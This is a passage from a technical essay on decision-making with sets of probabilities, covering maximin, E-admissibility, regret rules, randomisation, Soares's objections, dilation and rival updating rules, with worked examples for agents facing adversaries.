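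Troffaes (2018) proves in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* that these relations hold in general. Every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. A maximin option is also always maximal, because an option that was better under every distribution would have a higher lower expectation. But a maximin option need not be E-admissible; C, for example, is not.

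Narrowing the credal set can shorten but never lengthen the list of options that survive E-admissibility, maximality or interval dominance, so the length of the list reflects how much the agent knows. Maximin, by contrast, usually leaves one option even if the agent knows nothing. Of the first three rules, interval dominance takes the least computation. For 100 options it takes 200 calculations of a highest or lowest expected reward, while maximality takes 9,900. Troffaes therefore suggests filtering options with interval dominance before applying a stricter rule.

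### Regret

An option's regret in a state is the gap between its reward and the best reward available in that state. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, define its expected regret under a distribution as the average of this gap. An agent following the minimax regret rule takes the option whose highest expected regret over the set is lowest. A has a regret of 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, so its highest expected regret is 7, when p is 0.3. The highest expected regret is also 7 for B and 6 for C, so the agent takes C. Minimax regret agrees with maximin here because the best reward is 10 in both states, which makes every regret 10 minus the reward.

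Maximin and minimax regret can disagree when the best reward differs between states. Halpern and Leung imagine a robot that falls downstairs while delivering cakes and breaks either one or ten of them. Continuing earns 10,000 if one is broken and loses 10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cakes earns 0 in either case. Opening the box to check earns 5,001 if one is broken and loses 4,999 if ten are. A maximin robot goes back, since both other choices might lose. A robot that minimises its maximum regret opens the box, because checking is never more than 4,999 worse than the best choice, while continuing or going back can be 10,000 worse.

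An option's regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the first table also had an option E, with a reward of 16 in state 1 and −20 in state 2. A has a higher expected reward than E under every distribution in the set, so adding E should not change the agent's choice. But E raises the best reward in state 1 to 16. The highest expected regret is now 8.8 for A, 11.2 for B, 10.2 for C and 21 for E, so the agent switches from C to A. An opponent who can add options could therefore influence the agent's choice by adding ones the agent will never choose. Maximin does not have this weakness, because an option's lower expectation does not depend on the alternatives.

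*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) argues that a robust choice legitimately depends on its context, and that aversion to ambiguity is only a "semi-rational" response that appears when one insists on consistency between contexts. That may be right for a person whose options were not chosen to exploit them, but it is a poor defence of context-dependent choice for an agent whose opponent decides which options it has.

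Halpern and Leung's rule gives each distribution a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the expected regret by that weight before taking the maximum. If every weight is 1, the rule is ordinary minimax regret. As the weights of all but one distribution fall towards 0, it approaches maximising expected reward under that one. Weighting works with regret because regret is never negative, so lowering a distribution's weight makes it matter less to the maximum. If the agent instead weighted positive rewards and took the minimum, giving an implausible distribution a lower weight would shrink its reward and so make it matter more.

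The weights can come from data. Suppose the same process produces the state each time, with p unknown but fixed, and the agent has seen state 1 once. Halpern and Leung weight each distribution in proportion to the probability it gave the observation, so the weight here is p/0.7. The highest weighted regret is then about 3.6 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, so the agent takes A. A maximin agent that keeps every value of p from 0.3 to 0.7 still takes C. Halpern and Leung stress that weighting by past data makes sense only if the process is stable, but an opponent may change its behaviour because the agent has been learning from it.

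### Flipping a coin

So far the agent has had to choose A, B or C. Suppose it can also toss a fair coin, taking A on heads and B on tails. This option, M, gives a 50% chance of a reward of 10 in either state, so its expected reward is 5 under every distribution in the set. That is 1 more than C's expected reward whatever the value of p, and a maximin agent chooses M.

| Rule | From A, B and C | With M added |
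|---|---|---|
| Maximin | C | M |
| Hurwicz, with h = 0.6 | A or B | M |
| E-admissibility | A or B | A, B or M |
| Maximality | A, B or C | A, B or M |
| Interval dominance | A, B or C | A, B or M |
| Minimax regret | C | M |
| Weighted regret, after seeing state 1 once | A | A |

With M available, no rule permits C. Troffaes shows that maximality and E-admissibility always coincide once the agent may mix its options freely. In his example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and a maximin agent choosing among six bets takes the one that pays a sure 2.35. Another bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. An agent that picks between these two at random, taking the first with probability 20 per cent and the second with probability 80 per cent, has an expected reward of 2.4 however the coin lands. The objection that maximin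 favours options that are best under no distribution therefore applies only to agents that cannot randomise, and Halpern and Leung point out that some cannot.

The guarantee of 5 also requires the adversary to choose a distribution before it sees how the coin lands. If it sees the coin first, it sets p to 0.3 after heads and to 0.7 after tails, so the agent holds A when state 1 is unlikely and B when state 2 is unlikely. The agent's expected reward is 3 either way, and C again has the best guarantee because it always gives 4. Similarly, Omega's two questions were worth answering only if Ingrid could hide her coin toss. If an opponent can discover the starting value of a machine's random number generator, tossing a coin guarantees the machine only 3.

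### The axioms behind maximin

Gilboa and Schmeidler use six axioms in their theorem. Two, described earlier, are unusual: certainty-independence (about mixing with a sure outcome) and uncertainty aversion (about mixing two equally good options). The other four are more familiar.

1. Weak order: the agent can compare any two options, and its preferences are transitive.
2. Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
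3. Monotonicity: an option that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.
4. Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent between all options.

Non-degeneracy serves only to make the set of priors unique. The maximin rule follows from the other five.

A Bayesian satisfies all six axioms, because a single prior is a special case of a set of priors, but rejects the weakening of standard independence to certainty-independence. Standard independence says that mixing two options with the same third option never changes the preference between them. Certainty-independence requires this only when the third option pays the same in every state. In the table, a maximin agent is indifferent between A and B, which each guarantee 3. Mixing each of them half and half with B turns A into M, which guarantees 5, and leaves B unchanged. The agent now strictly prefers M to B,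 which standard independence forbids. If A and B are instead mixed with C, both mixtures guarantee 3.5, so the agent remains indifferent, as certainty-independence requires.

Bayesians object that if A and B are equally good, a lottery that yields one or the other cannot be better than both. Gilboa and Schmeidler answer that this ignores hedging. They define a mixture state by state, so that the agent faces a lottery within each state. M then gives an even chance of 10 in both states, and the unknown p no longer affects the agent. This answer is persuasive when the lottery comes after the state, since no adversary can then react to it. It is less persuasive when the agent tosses a coin beforehand, because once the coin has landed the agent holds either A or B and is no longer hedged.

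Halpern and Leung show that regret rules satisfy full independence if every option on the menu is mixed in the same way, but the rules' rankings change with the menu. Maximin rankings don't depend on the menu, but they violate full independence. Expected utility satisfies full independence and gives rankings that don't depend on the menu, which is a large part of its appeal.

The set that the theorem yields also may not match the agent's beliefs, because it summarises the agent's choices, and caution can shape those choices as much as evidence does. For example, in a problem with two states, a Hurwicz agent with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 and an h of 0.75 makes the same choices as a maximin agent with a range of 0.4 to 0.6, even though their beliefs differ.

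### The least favourable prior

We can treat the decision as a game in which the agent picks a mixture of options, the adversary picks p, and neither sees the other's choice. The agent can guarantee itself 5 by playing M. The adversary can hold the agent to 5 by setting p to 0.5, because A and B are then worth 5 each and C is worth 4. The minimax theorem, first proved by John von Neumann, implies that these two figures are always equal if the agent has finitely many options, may mix them, and has a closed, convex credal set. Without the coin, the agent can guarantee only 4, but the adversary still cannot push the best option below 5.

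Here p = 0.5 is the least favourable prior. For a Bayesian who starts from it, no option is better than M, so in this one problem the maximin agent acts like an ordinary Bayesian. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2011) use a similar point to answer the objection that maximin is too pessimistic. They note that the maximin choice is often also the best choice under a maximum entropy prior, which is roughly the most evenly spread distribution in the set, and few people consider such priors pessimistic. In this example, the least favourable prior is also the maximum entropy prior.

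A single prior, p = 0.5, can reproduce the choice of M, but only the set of priors gives a reason to prefer it. At p = 0.5, the options A, B and M are all worth 5, so the Bayesian may take any of them. If p is really 0.3, A is worth 3 and M is still worth 5.

The least favourable prior also changes with the rewards. If B's reward in state 2 were 20 instead of 10, it would be p = 2/3. If the reward were 40, it would be p = 0.7, and the agent would simply take B. So no single prior can replace the set across different problems. For example, the same maximin agent takes C when choosing between A and C, and also when choosing between B and C. A Bayesian would take C over A only if they thought p was at most 0.4, and C over B only if they thought it was at least 0.6, so no single prior leads to both choices. To imitate the maximin agent with single priors, a designer would have to work out a new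 one for each problem, and would need the set to do it.

A Bayesian can reply that an agent's decisions all belong to one large problem, which has one least favourable prior. If one agent faced both choices and the rewards added up, taking A and B would give a total reward of 10 in either state, compared with 8 for taking C twice. A maximin agent that considered the choices together would take A and B, and so would a Bayesian with a prior of 0.5. The set of priors helps most when an agent meets separate problems that its designer did not foresee.

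### Maximin or E-admissibility

Teddy Seidenfeld has long compared maximin with E-admissibility, and Troffaes reports that Seidenfeld's case against maximin concerns sequential decisions. The rules differ even over a single decision. A maximin agent ranks all its options but violates standard independence. An agent using Levi's E-admissibility respects independence, because expected utility under each prior in its set does, but it has no complete ranking.

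E-admissibility does not reduce to comparing options in pairs. If only A and C are available, C is permissible because it is better than A when p is below 0.4. C is also permissible if only B and C are available, but not if all three are. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* collects properties like this one to tell rules apart.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that comparison in pairs can also fail when the agent may mix its options, if the set of distributions is not closed. Suppose a forecaster states a probability t for state 1 and earns 1 − (1 − t)² if it occurs and 1 − t² if it does not. The best forecast is then always p, the probability of state 1. Suppose also that the set contains every p between 0.5 and 0.7 but not 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 is best under no member, so it is not E-admissible. Maximality still keeps it, because no rival beats it under every member.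 For example, it does better than a forecast of 0.52 whenever p is below 0.51. Credal sets are closed by definition here, meaning they include their limits, so they avoid the problem.

The two agents also differ if both rewards of A increase by 0.1. A maximin agent then strictly prefers A to B, because 3.1 is more than 3, but for Levi's agent both are still permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this insensitivity to small improvements distinguishes options that an agent cannot compare from options it considers equally good. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that such an agent will be paralysed. The encyclopedia replies that representing incomparable options was one of the reasons for using sets. Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, adds that when uncertainty is severe, rationality may do no more than rule some options out.

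That reply works for a theory of belief, but a machine has to choose an action. Levi proposed applying a worst-case test only to the E-admissible options. This rule selects A or B from A, B and C, and each guarantees 3, although C guarantees 4. Once M is available, Levi's agent and the maximin agent both take it. The choice between the two rules therefore matters less than the literature suggests for an agent that can randomise in secret, as long as Levi's rule includes the worst-case test. Without the test, Levi's rule permits A even when M is available, and an adversary can limit an agent that chooses A to 3.

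### Soares's case against maximin

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2014), in *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule*, argues that maximin, or maximising minimum expected utility (MMEU), does not provide the caution expected of it. In his example, an agent faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open one of two drawers. The safe drawer pays $2 in the worse box and $10 in the better one. In the worse box, the risky drawer loses $1,000 with a probability of 99 per cent and otherwise pays more than $99,200, so its average payoff exceeds $2. A maximin agent plans for the worse box, so it opens the risky drawer and, if it does face that box, nearly always loses $1,000.

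The example shows that maximin guards against unknown probabilities and not against bad luck when the probabilities are known, but this may not be a flaw. Most people would avoid the risky drawer because an average in dollars understates how much losing $1,000 hurts, and Soares himself says that this caution belongs in the conversion of money into utility. He would give up a little money on average to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $898, but would accept the same gamble if the figures were in units of utility. In those units, a Bayesian who knew that the box was the worse one would open the risky drawer too.

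But utility cannot explain every kind of caution. In Ellsberg's urns, each bet pays either $100 or nothing. However much an agent values $100, only the chance of winning affects which bet has the higher expected utility, so no utility function explains a preference for the urn with known contents. Soares would say this preference is a mistake. The disagreement is over whether not knowing the odds is itself a reason to choose differently.

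Soares's tennis example is more damaging, but it is a weaker argument against maximin than it is against sets that exclude nothing and agents that cannot randomise. Two players have finished a match, and the agent knows that one of them was certain to win but not which one. Its probability for the first player ranges from 0 to 1. A bookmaker offers a billion to one on whichever player the agent names. Under the maximin rule the agent refuses, which is absurd, because each bet has a lower expectation of −1 for a stake of 1. If the range were 0.001 to 0.999, either bet would have a lower expectation of about a million, so the agent would accept. Even with the full range, the agent could toss a coin to decide which player to name, for an expected gain of about half a billion whoever won. The match is over, so nobody can change its result in response to the toss.

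Soares also objects that a maximin agent must play defensively forever, even in a benign environment. This is true if the credal set never narrows, but a set like the one in Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model narrows with experience, and the agent becomes less cautious as it does. His remaining objection, that the line between Knightian and ordinary uncertainty is arbitrary, is harder to answer. He argues that all uncertainty is in the agent's head, so there is no reason to treat part of it as if an adversary controlled it. However, an adversary sometimes does control part of what the agent is uncertain about, and the designer may know which part.

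### Real opponents and imagined ones

Maximin is the right rule when another player chooses freely from the set of distributions, loses whatever the agent gains, and plays well. Grünwald and Halpern model this as a game against a bookie who picks a distribution from the set before the agent moves. They show that maximin play is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. In the example, the agent plays M and the bookie sets p to 0.5. Neither gains by switching, because M gives the agent 5 whatever p is, and no option gives it more than 5 when p is 0.5.

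Soares accepts most of this. He says that if he faced a real adversary, he would be as paranoid as anyone and would still maximise expected utility. The minimax theorem shows that he could do both by adopting the least favourable prior. But to find that prior, he would have to solve the same game as the maximin agent, and he would also need to consider the worst case to rule out A and B.

The conditions matter because few opponents meet them all. Suppose a thief profits from state 1 whatever the agent does, and so sets p to 0.7. An agent that knows this takes A and earns 7, while a maximin agent earns 5. A maximin agent also misses gains when an opponent wants to hurt it but plays carelessly. The set can also be too small for the opponent. A reader of Soares's essay describes someone who tosses a fair coin, looks at it, and invites bets. One half is a reasonable probability for heads, but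 an agent that offers to take either side will lose every time because the other party knows the result. Against that opponent, the set has to include every probability from 0 to 1.

When there is no opponent, maximin is a form of caution that can reduce what the agent earns. If p is 0.7, M earns 2 less than A, but if p is 0.3, M earns 2 more. An agent limited to A, B and C loses more by being cautious, because C earns 1 less on average than A or B if the true p is as likely to be high as low. Whether to accept that loss depends on how much the agent would lose by trusting a wrong prior.

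The same agent can need a single probability for some events and a range of probabilities for others. In the network of the previous section, an attacker chooses when to strike, while disks fail by chance. If years of records show that two per cent of disks fail each year, a designer can use that figure for disks and a range for attacks. The agent will then guard against the attacker's most harmful choice and weigh disk failures by their probability. Soares's objection to dividing uncertainty in two has little force here, because the division depends on whether an adversary controls the event.

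## Updating on evidence and the problem of dilation

Every decision rule starts from a credal set, which changes as evidence arrives. The earlier alarm calculations used the generalised Bayes rule, which conditions every member of the set on what the agent saw. After the agent observes B, the lower probability of an event A is the smallest value of P(A and B)/P(B) across all members P of the set, and the upper probability is the largest. Every member must give B a positive probability, since otherwise some of these ratios are undefined.

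With a single prior, if observing B raises the probability of A, then observing the absence of B must lower it, because the two posteriors, weighted by the probability of each observation, average to the prior. Each prior in a credal set obeys this law too, but which prior gives the highest or lowest probability of A can depend on the observation. The interval of probabilities for A can therefore widen whatever the agent observes. This is the dilation in the earlier example of attacks and alarms.

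### Two tosses of a fair coin

In Peter Walley's standard example, someone tosses a fair coin twice. How they make the second toss may depend on how the first one landed. The agent knows nothing about the strength or direction of this dependence, but it knows that each toss, taken alone, has a 0.5 probability of heads.

Let p be the probability that both tosses land heads. If the second toss always lands opposite to the first, p is 0, and if it always matches, p is 0.5. The credal set allows everything in between. After the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second is p/0.5, or 2p. After tails, it is (0.5 − p)/0.5, or 1 − 2p. Both range from 0 to 1 as p varies from 0 to 0.5. The agent therefore starts with a probability of exactly 0.5 for heads on the second toss, but once it sees the first toss, its probability becomes the whole interval from 0 to 1, whichever way that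 toss landed.

Suppose a maximin agent owns a ticket that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads. Before the first toss, every member of the set values the ticket at 0.5, so its lower expectation is 0.5. Once the agent has seen the first toss, the lower expectation is 0. If someone then offers 0.1 for the ticket, the agent sells. The agent can foresee that looking will leave it with 0.1 instead of a ticket it now values at 0.5, so it would pay up to 0.4 not to see the first toss.

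The observation harms the agent only if someone offers to buy the ticket, since otherwise the agent would keep it. The offer of 0.1 is higher than it needs to be, because the agent would accept any price above 0.

### Why free evidence never hurts a Bayesian

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before making a decision. After looking, it can still make the choice it would have made without looking. It makes the best choice given each observation, so its expected reward, averaged over the observations, is at least as high as if it had not looked.

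If a Bayesian with p = 0.4 is offered 0.6 for the ticket and doesn't look, it sells, because the ticket is worth only 0.5. If it looks, it keeps the ticket after heads, when it is worth 0.8, and sells for 0.6 after tails, when it is worth 0.2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so looking yields 0.7 on average, which is 0.1 more than not looking.

The proof fails for the maximin agent because its worst case changes with the observation. After heads, the worst member of the set is p = 0, and after tails it is p = 0.5. No member considers the ticket worthless after both. Under every one of them, the ticket's values after heads and after tails still average 0.5, and selling for 0.1 is a bad plan. The agent sells anyway because it takes the minimum again after each observation. (This is a case of time inconsistency, in which the best plan beforehand differs from the best choice afterwards.)

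Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out the conflict with dilation to Good, who published a reply, *A little learning can be dangerous*, in 1974.

### What control of the evidence is worth

Anyone who decides what such an agent sees can profit from the conflict. They can show the agent the first toss and then buy the ticket at a low price, or they can threaten to show the toss and demand payment not to. They can do either without knowing anything about how the tosses are related.

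Dilation can stop an agent from working. Suppose an agent guarding a network knows that the probability of an attack on any day is 0.05. Staying connected earns 1 on a quiet day and −10 on a day with an attack, and disconnecting earns 0. The agent stays connected, because the expected reward is 0.45. Then an outsider starts to send it a number every morning, odd on half of all days and even on the rest. If the credal set leaves open how these numbers relate to attacks, the probability of an attack after either kind of number is anywhere from 0 to 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. In the worst case, staying connected now has an expected reward of −0.1, so the agent disconnects every day. An agent that ignored the numbers would earn 0.45 a day on average under every member of the same set.

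A designer who knows that the sender has no information about attacks can prevent dilation by making the numbers independent of attacks in every member of the credal set. This assumption would be dangerous if the sender might be the attacker.

Randomising sometimes helps as well. If the ticket's owner can swap it for one that pays on tails, it can toss a private fair coin to decide whether to swap. Its expected reward is then 0.5 whatever the probability of heads, so it has no reason to sell for 0.1. Randomising doesn't help the network agent in the same way, because choosing at random between staying connected and disconnecting reduces its expected loss but doesn't eliminate it.

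### When dilation happens

Dilation requires a credal set that leaves open how the event and the observation are related. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, review their results on which sets are prone to it. If learning whether B happened dilates A, the set contains a member under which A and B are independent. The members that give A its lowest probability after B must make A and B negatively dependent, so that B makes A less likely, and the members that give A its highest probability after B must make them positively dependent. In the two-toss example, p = 0.25 makes the tosses independent, p = 0 gives the lowest probability after heads, and p = 0.5 gives the highest.

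These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for dilation. Suppose the set contains two distributions, P and Q, and all their mixtures. The first toss is fair under both, and the second lands heads with probability 0.45 under P and 0.55 under Q. If the tosses were independent, the probability of two heads would be 0.225 under P and 0.275 under Q. Instead, it is 0.225 − γ under P and 0.275 + γ under Q. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second ranges from 0.45 to 0.55.

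| γ | After heads on the first toss | After tails on the first toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.65 |

When γ is 0.04, heads widens the interval and tails narrows it, so there is no dilation. When γ is 0.10, both outcomes widen it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld's formula gives γ = 0.05 as the threshold for sets of this form. Dilation requires the uncertainty about how the tosses are related to be large compared with the uncertainty about the second toss itself.

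In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler tried to give a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient for dilation in general. They considered all the members that come close to the ends of the interval after an observation, not only those that reach them. They claimed that dilation occurs exactly when, for every possible observation, the members near the low end make the event and the observation negatively dependent and those near the high end make them positively dependent. The row with γ = 0.04 meets this condition, yet observing tails narrows the interval.

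Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, used a similar case to show that the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Their event starts with an interval of 0.25 to 0.625. One observation widens it to between 0.06 and 0.92, but the other gives 0.27 to 0.83, which doesn't contain the original interval. They traced the error to a step in the proof that uses a member's probability for the event before the observation when it needs the probability after. Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, acknowledged a counterexample and offered a repair. Wasserman and Seidenfeld had already found a necessary and sufficient condition for observations with only two outcomes, which still holds.

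These results affect the choice of set. Contaminating the whole joint distribution of attacks and alarms, a repair considered in the earlier section, leads to dilation whenever the observation is close enough to independent of the event under the baseline. The alarm is informative, so with the baseline figures Wasserman and Seidenfeld's formula gives dilation only if ε exceeds 0.76. If the observation is a coin toss that is independent of attacks under the baseline, any positive ε causes dilation. With ε at 0.1, the interval for the probability of an attack widens from 0.09–0.19 to 0.08–0.26 whichever way the coin lands, because the set includes distributions in which the coin and attacks are correlated.

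Wasserman and Seidenfeld consider sets of priors around a uniform distribution on an interval that treat all regions of equal size alike, and find that only density-ratio sets are immune to dilation. Among these sets, immunity depends on shape, whatever the size. But it covers only events within the original model. If any event has an imprecise probability, and the designer adds a fair coin and another event of suitable probability, all independent of one another, then some event in the enlarged model dilates. A designer who accepts that fair coins exist can therefore guarantee immunity only by using a single prior.

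It is less clear how often dilation affects questions people care about. Wasserman and Seidenfeld could not say in 1994, and advised robust Bayesians neither to worry about the problem nor to dismiss it. They mention an expert system whose developers encountered dilation and suggested not collecting the information that caused it. They also show that ordinary noisy data can prevent dilation where observing an event directly would cause it. However, Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997) found in *Divisive conditioning* that dilation appears in some robust Bayesian models even in the limit of large samples.

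### Other ways to update

Gong and Meng compare conditioning every member of a credal set with two other ways to update the set. Under Dempster's rule, the upper probability of A after B is the highest probability that any member gives to A and B together, divided by the highest that any member gives to B. These two maxima may come from different members. Under the geometric rule, the lower probability of A after B is the lowest probability that any member gives to A and B together, divided by the lowest that any member gives to B. Under either rule, the other end of the interval for A is 1 minus the rule's result for "not A".

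They test the rules on a puzzle about three prisoners, A, B and C. One of them, chosen at random, will be paroled, and the other two will die. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully names B. If C is the one paroled, the guard had to name B. If A is, the guard could have named B or C, and named B with unknown probability δ. The probability that A lives is then δ/(1 + δ).

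The generalised Bayes rule lets δ take every value, so when the guard names B, A's chance goes from exactly 1/3 to between 0 and 1/2. The same would happen if the guard named C, so this is dilation. Dempster's rule gives 1/2, as if the guard were certain to name B whenever A has the parole. The geometric rule gives 0, as if the guard would never name B in that case. Each rule gives the same answer if the guard names C, but the assumptions behind its two answers are inconsistent. Under Dempster's rule, for example, the guard would have to be certain to name B and also certain to name C when A has the parole.

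Gong and Meng call this fault sure loss, because the probability of an event moves in the same direction whatever the agent learns. Before the guard speaks, an agent using Dempster's rule would sell for 0.35 a ticket that pays 1 if A lives. Afterwards it would buy the ticket back for 0.45, losing 0.10 whoever lives. An agent using the geometric rule would buy the ticket for 0.30 before the guard speaks and sell it for 0.05 afterwards.

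Contraction, the opposite of dilation, occurs when an interval narrows whatever the agent observes. It is suspicious because an agent that knows its interval will narrow could have narrowed it before observing anything. Gong and Meng illustrate contraction with a pre-election poll involving two candidates and two parties. In their invented figures, 40 per cent of respondents state both their party and their candidate, 20 per cent state only a party, 20 per cent only a candidate, and 20 per cent neither. Support for one candidate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The table shows how that interval changes after the agent learns a voter's party. By symmetry, the result is the same for either party.

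| Rule | Prisoner A's chance (1/3 before) | Support for the candidate (0.30 to 0.70 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes | 0 to 1/2: dilation | 0.17 to 0.83: dilation |
| Dempster's rule | 1/2: sure loss | 0.29 to 0.71: dilation |
| Geometric rule | 0: sure loss | 0.33 to 0.67: contraction |

Gong and Meng prove that this pattern holds for a broad class of credal sets. If an observation with two outcomes dilates an event under Dempster's rule, it contracts the event under the geometric rule, and vice versa. They also prove that the generalised Bayes rule always gives the widest interval of the three rules and never causes contraction or sure loss. Walley and others therefore regard it as the only coherent way to update.

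However, the generalised Bayes rule alone does not protect an agent from sure loss. The proof that it does also assumes that the agent trades only when the price is favourable under every distribution in its set. Such an agent would not sell its ticket on the second toss for 0.1, since the ticket might be worth 1. A maximin agent would sell, because a sure 0.1 is better than the ticket's lower expectation of 0. If it had bought the ticket for 0.45, as it would have been willing to do beforehand, it would lose 0.35 however the coins landed.

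The right update also depends on what a message means. Gong and Meng discuss a puzzle from the statistician Andrew Gelman, in which a boxer fights a wrestler and someone tosses a fair coin. Nobody knows anything about the fighters' chances. A witness then reports that the boxer won if and only if the coin landed heads. If the witness saw both events and noticed that they matched, the agent still knows nothing about the boxer, and the generalised Bayes interval of 0 to 1 is reasonable. If the witness means that the coin decides the fight, the boxer's chance is exactly 1/2, as Dempster's rule gives. Gong and Meng draw on the statistician Glenn Shafer's point that an agent needs a protocol, an account of what it could have learned as well as what it did learn. The prisoner lacks one because he does not know how the guard chooses between names. Someone who controls an agent's evidence is in the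 guard's position, and may choose δ to increase the agent's loss.

Dilation need not spoil a decision. Suppose prisoner A may exchange fates with C after the guard names B. A's chance of living is at most 1/2 and C's is at least 1/2, so A should switch. All three rules agree on this. (It is the Monty Hall problem, with parole in place of the car.)

### Narrowing without evidence

Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, studied which procedures can narrow an event's probability interval whatever is observed. They call this effect constriction because "contraction" already has another meaning in belief revision. Conditioning every member of a closed credal set can never produce constriction. Some member gives the event its lowest probability, and that member's posterior probabilities must average to its prior, so at least one observation must leave that member's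 probability for the event the same or lower.

The exception is a set that excludes its limits. Caprio and Seidenfeld let an event's probability lie strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 and construct an experiment with infinitely many outcomes, each of which gives the event an exact probability inside that range. Even then, some outcomes give probabilities arbitrarily close to 0.4 or 0.6, so no fixed part of the range disappears.

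Other procedures constrict easily, often without new evidence. Members of a group can average their probabilities repeatedly until they agree, or an analyst can pick the maximum entropy distribution from the set. These may be sensible ways to settle on a number, but an agent that uses one discards distributions that its evidence still allows, so its guarantee no longer covers an adversary who chooses one of those distributions.

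### White's coin

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation discredits sets of priors altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example. An agent knows nothing about a proposition X. Someone who knows whether X is true writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, then paints over the coin so that nobody can tell heads from tails by looking. They toss it, and it lands with "X" showing. What is the probability that it landed heads?

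If the coin shows "X", it landed heads exactly if X is true, so each probability function in the agent's set now gives heads the same probability as X. Because the agent is completely ignorant about X, its probability for heads goes from 1/2 to the interval from 0 to 1. The same happens if the coin shows "not X". White finds this absurd, because a label that means nothing to the agent seems irrelevant to how a fair coin landed.

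White also appeals to the reflection principle, which requires an agent's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. The agent knows that its interval for heads will soon be 0 to 1 whichever label shows. The principle implies that its interval should already be 0 to 1, but everyone agrees that a fair coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads.

James Joyce replies that the label is strong evidence, but the agent does not know whether it favours heads or tails. On seeing "X", someone who was 90 per cent sure of X would rightly become 90 per cent sure of heads, and someone who was 90 per cent sure that X is false would become 90 per cent sure of tails. The label is irrelevant only to an agent whose probability for X is exactly 1/2. Treating it as irrelevant therefore means claiming a precise opinion about X, which the agent does not have.

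This answers the charge of irrelevance well. White can say that the agent should have a probability of 1/2 for X because it has no more reason to believe X than to doubt it. But then the case against dilation depends on a rule for assigning single priors under ignorance, which anyone who adopts a credal set has already rejected.

Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum have a different explanation for why White's example seems strange. The agent learns that one thing is true if and only if another is, and they argue that people have poor intuitions about such evidence even with precise probabilities. The person who was 90 per cent sure of X, for example, now has an opinion about a coin that comes from an opinion about, say, geography. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that this explains every case. It does not seem to explain Walley's two tosses, where the agent sees a coin land heads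 or tails.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, like Joyce, answer the argument from reflection by looking at the whole set instead of the interval for one event. Every member satisfies the principle, because its later probabilities for heads average to 1/2. The agent's two possible future states also differ, although both give heads an interval of 0 to 1. For example, a member that was 90 per cent sure of X gives heads 0.9 after "X" and 0.1 after "not X". The intervals don't show this difference, so they summarise the agent's beliefs poorly.

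Constantinos Goutis made a similar point in a comment published with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper. Before the observation, the agent has a precise probability for heads but an imprecise one for heads and the observation together. In Walley's example, that joint probability ranges from 0 to 0.5. On this view, dilation reveals uncertainty that was already there. The drawback is that the width of an interval no longer shows how much evidence supports it. A probability of exactly 1/2 for the second toss may reflect only the symmetry of the set-up, so the intervals don't always show the contrast between tested and untested coins that helped to motivate sets of priors.

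Pedersen and Wheeler think that both White and Joyce conflate different kinds of independence. Two events are stochastically independent if, under every prior in the agent's set, the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities. An observation is epistemically irrelevant to an event if learning its outcome leaves the event's probability interval unchanged. These conditions are equivalent for a single prior, but with a set of priors, one event can be irrelevant to another without the reverse holding, and irrelevance does not imply stochastic independence. They say that White wrongly assumes otherwise, and that Joyce wrongly thinks the theory forces the agent to accept dilation. In their view, an agent that knows an observation is irrelevant should include that knowledge in its model, and they call dilation "improper" when the model omits it.

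That is sound advice when the agent has such knowledge, as with a sender who cannot know about attacks, but it is harder to apply to White's coin. Any single distribution that gives heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after each label must also give X a probability of 1/2. An agent that conditions every distribution in its set therefore cannot treat the label as irrelevant and remain ignorant about X. To do both, it would have to let its judgement of irrelevance override conditioning.

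The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, but this conflicts with Bayesian conditioning. In later work, Bradley and Steele take a more moderate position and argue that Good's theorem partly holds for sets of priors. But none of the replies to White solves the practical problem that an agent can correctly explain why its interval widened and still sell a ticket worth 0.5 for 0.1.

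Wasserman and Seidenfeld disagreed about how serious dilation is. It violates a principle they state, which is roughly that an agent should reject a bet now if it would reject the bet by a clear margin after every possible observation. Their paper says that Wasserman finds such violations unacceptable, but does not say the same of Seidenfeld. They agree that it matters why the agent has a set of probabilities. More work will make the dilation fade if the set stands for a precise opinion that nobody has finished working out, but not if the set completely describes the agent's beliefs.

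A designer may be able to narrow the set of probabilities by investigating how the observation and the event are related. Suppose tests of Walley's coin show that p, the probability of two heads, lies between 0.2 and 0.3. The probability of heads on the second toss still dilates, but only from 0.5 to between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent will no longer sell its ticket for less than 0.4, and would pay at most 0.1 not to look. These bounds hold only if whoever tosses the coin keeps tossing it as they did during the tests.

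## Establishing what the adversary knows when it chooses

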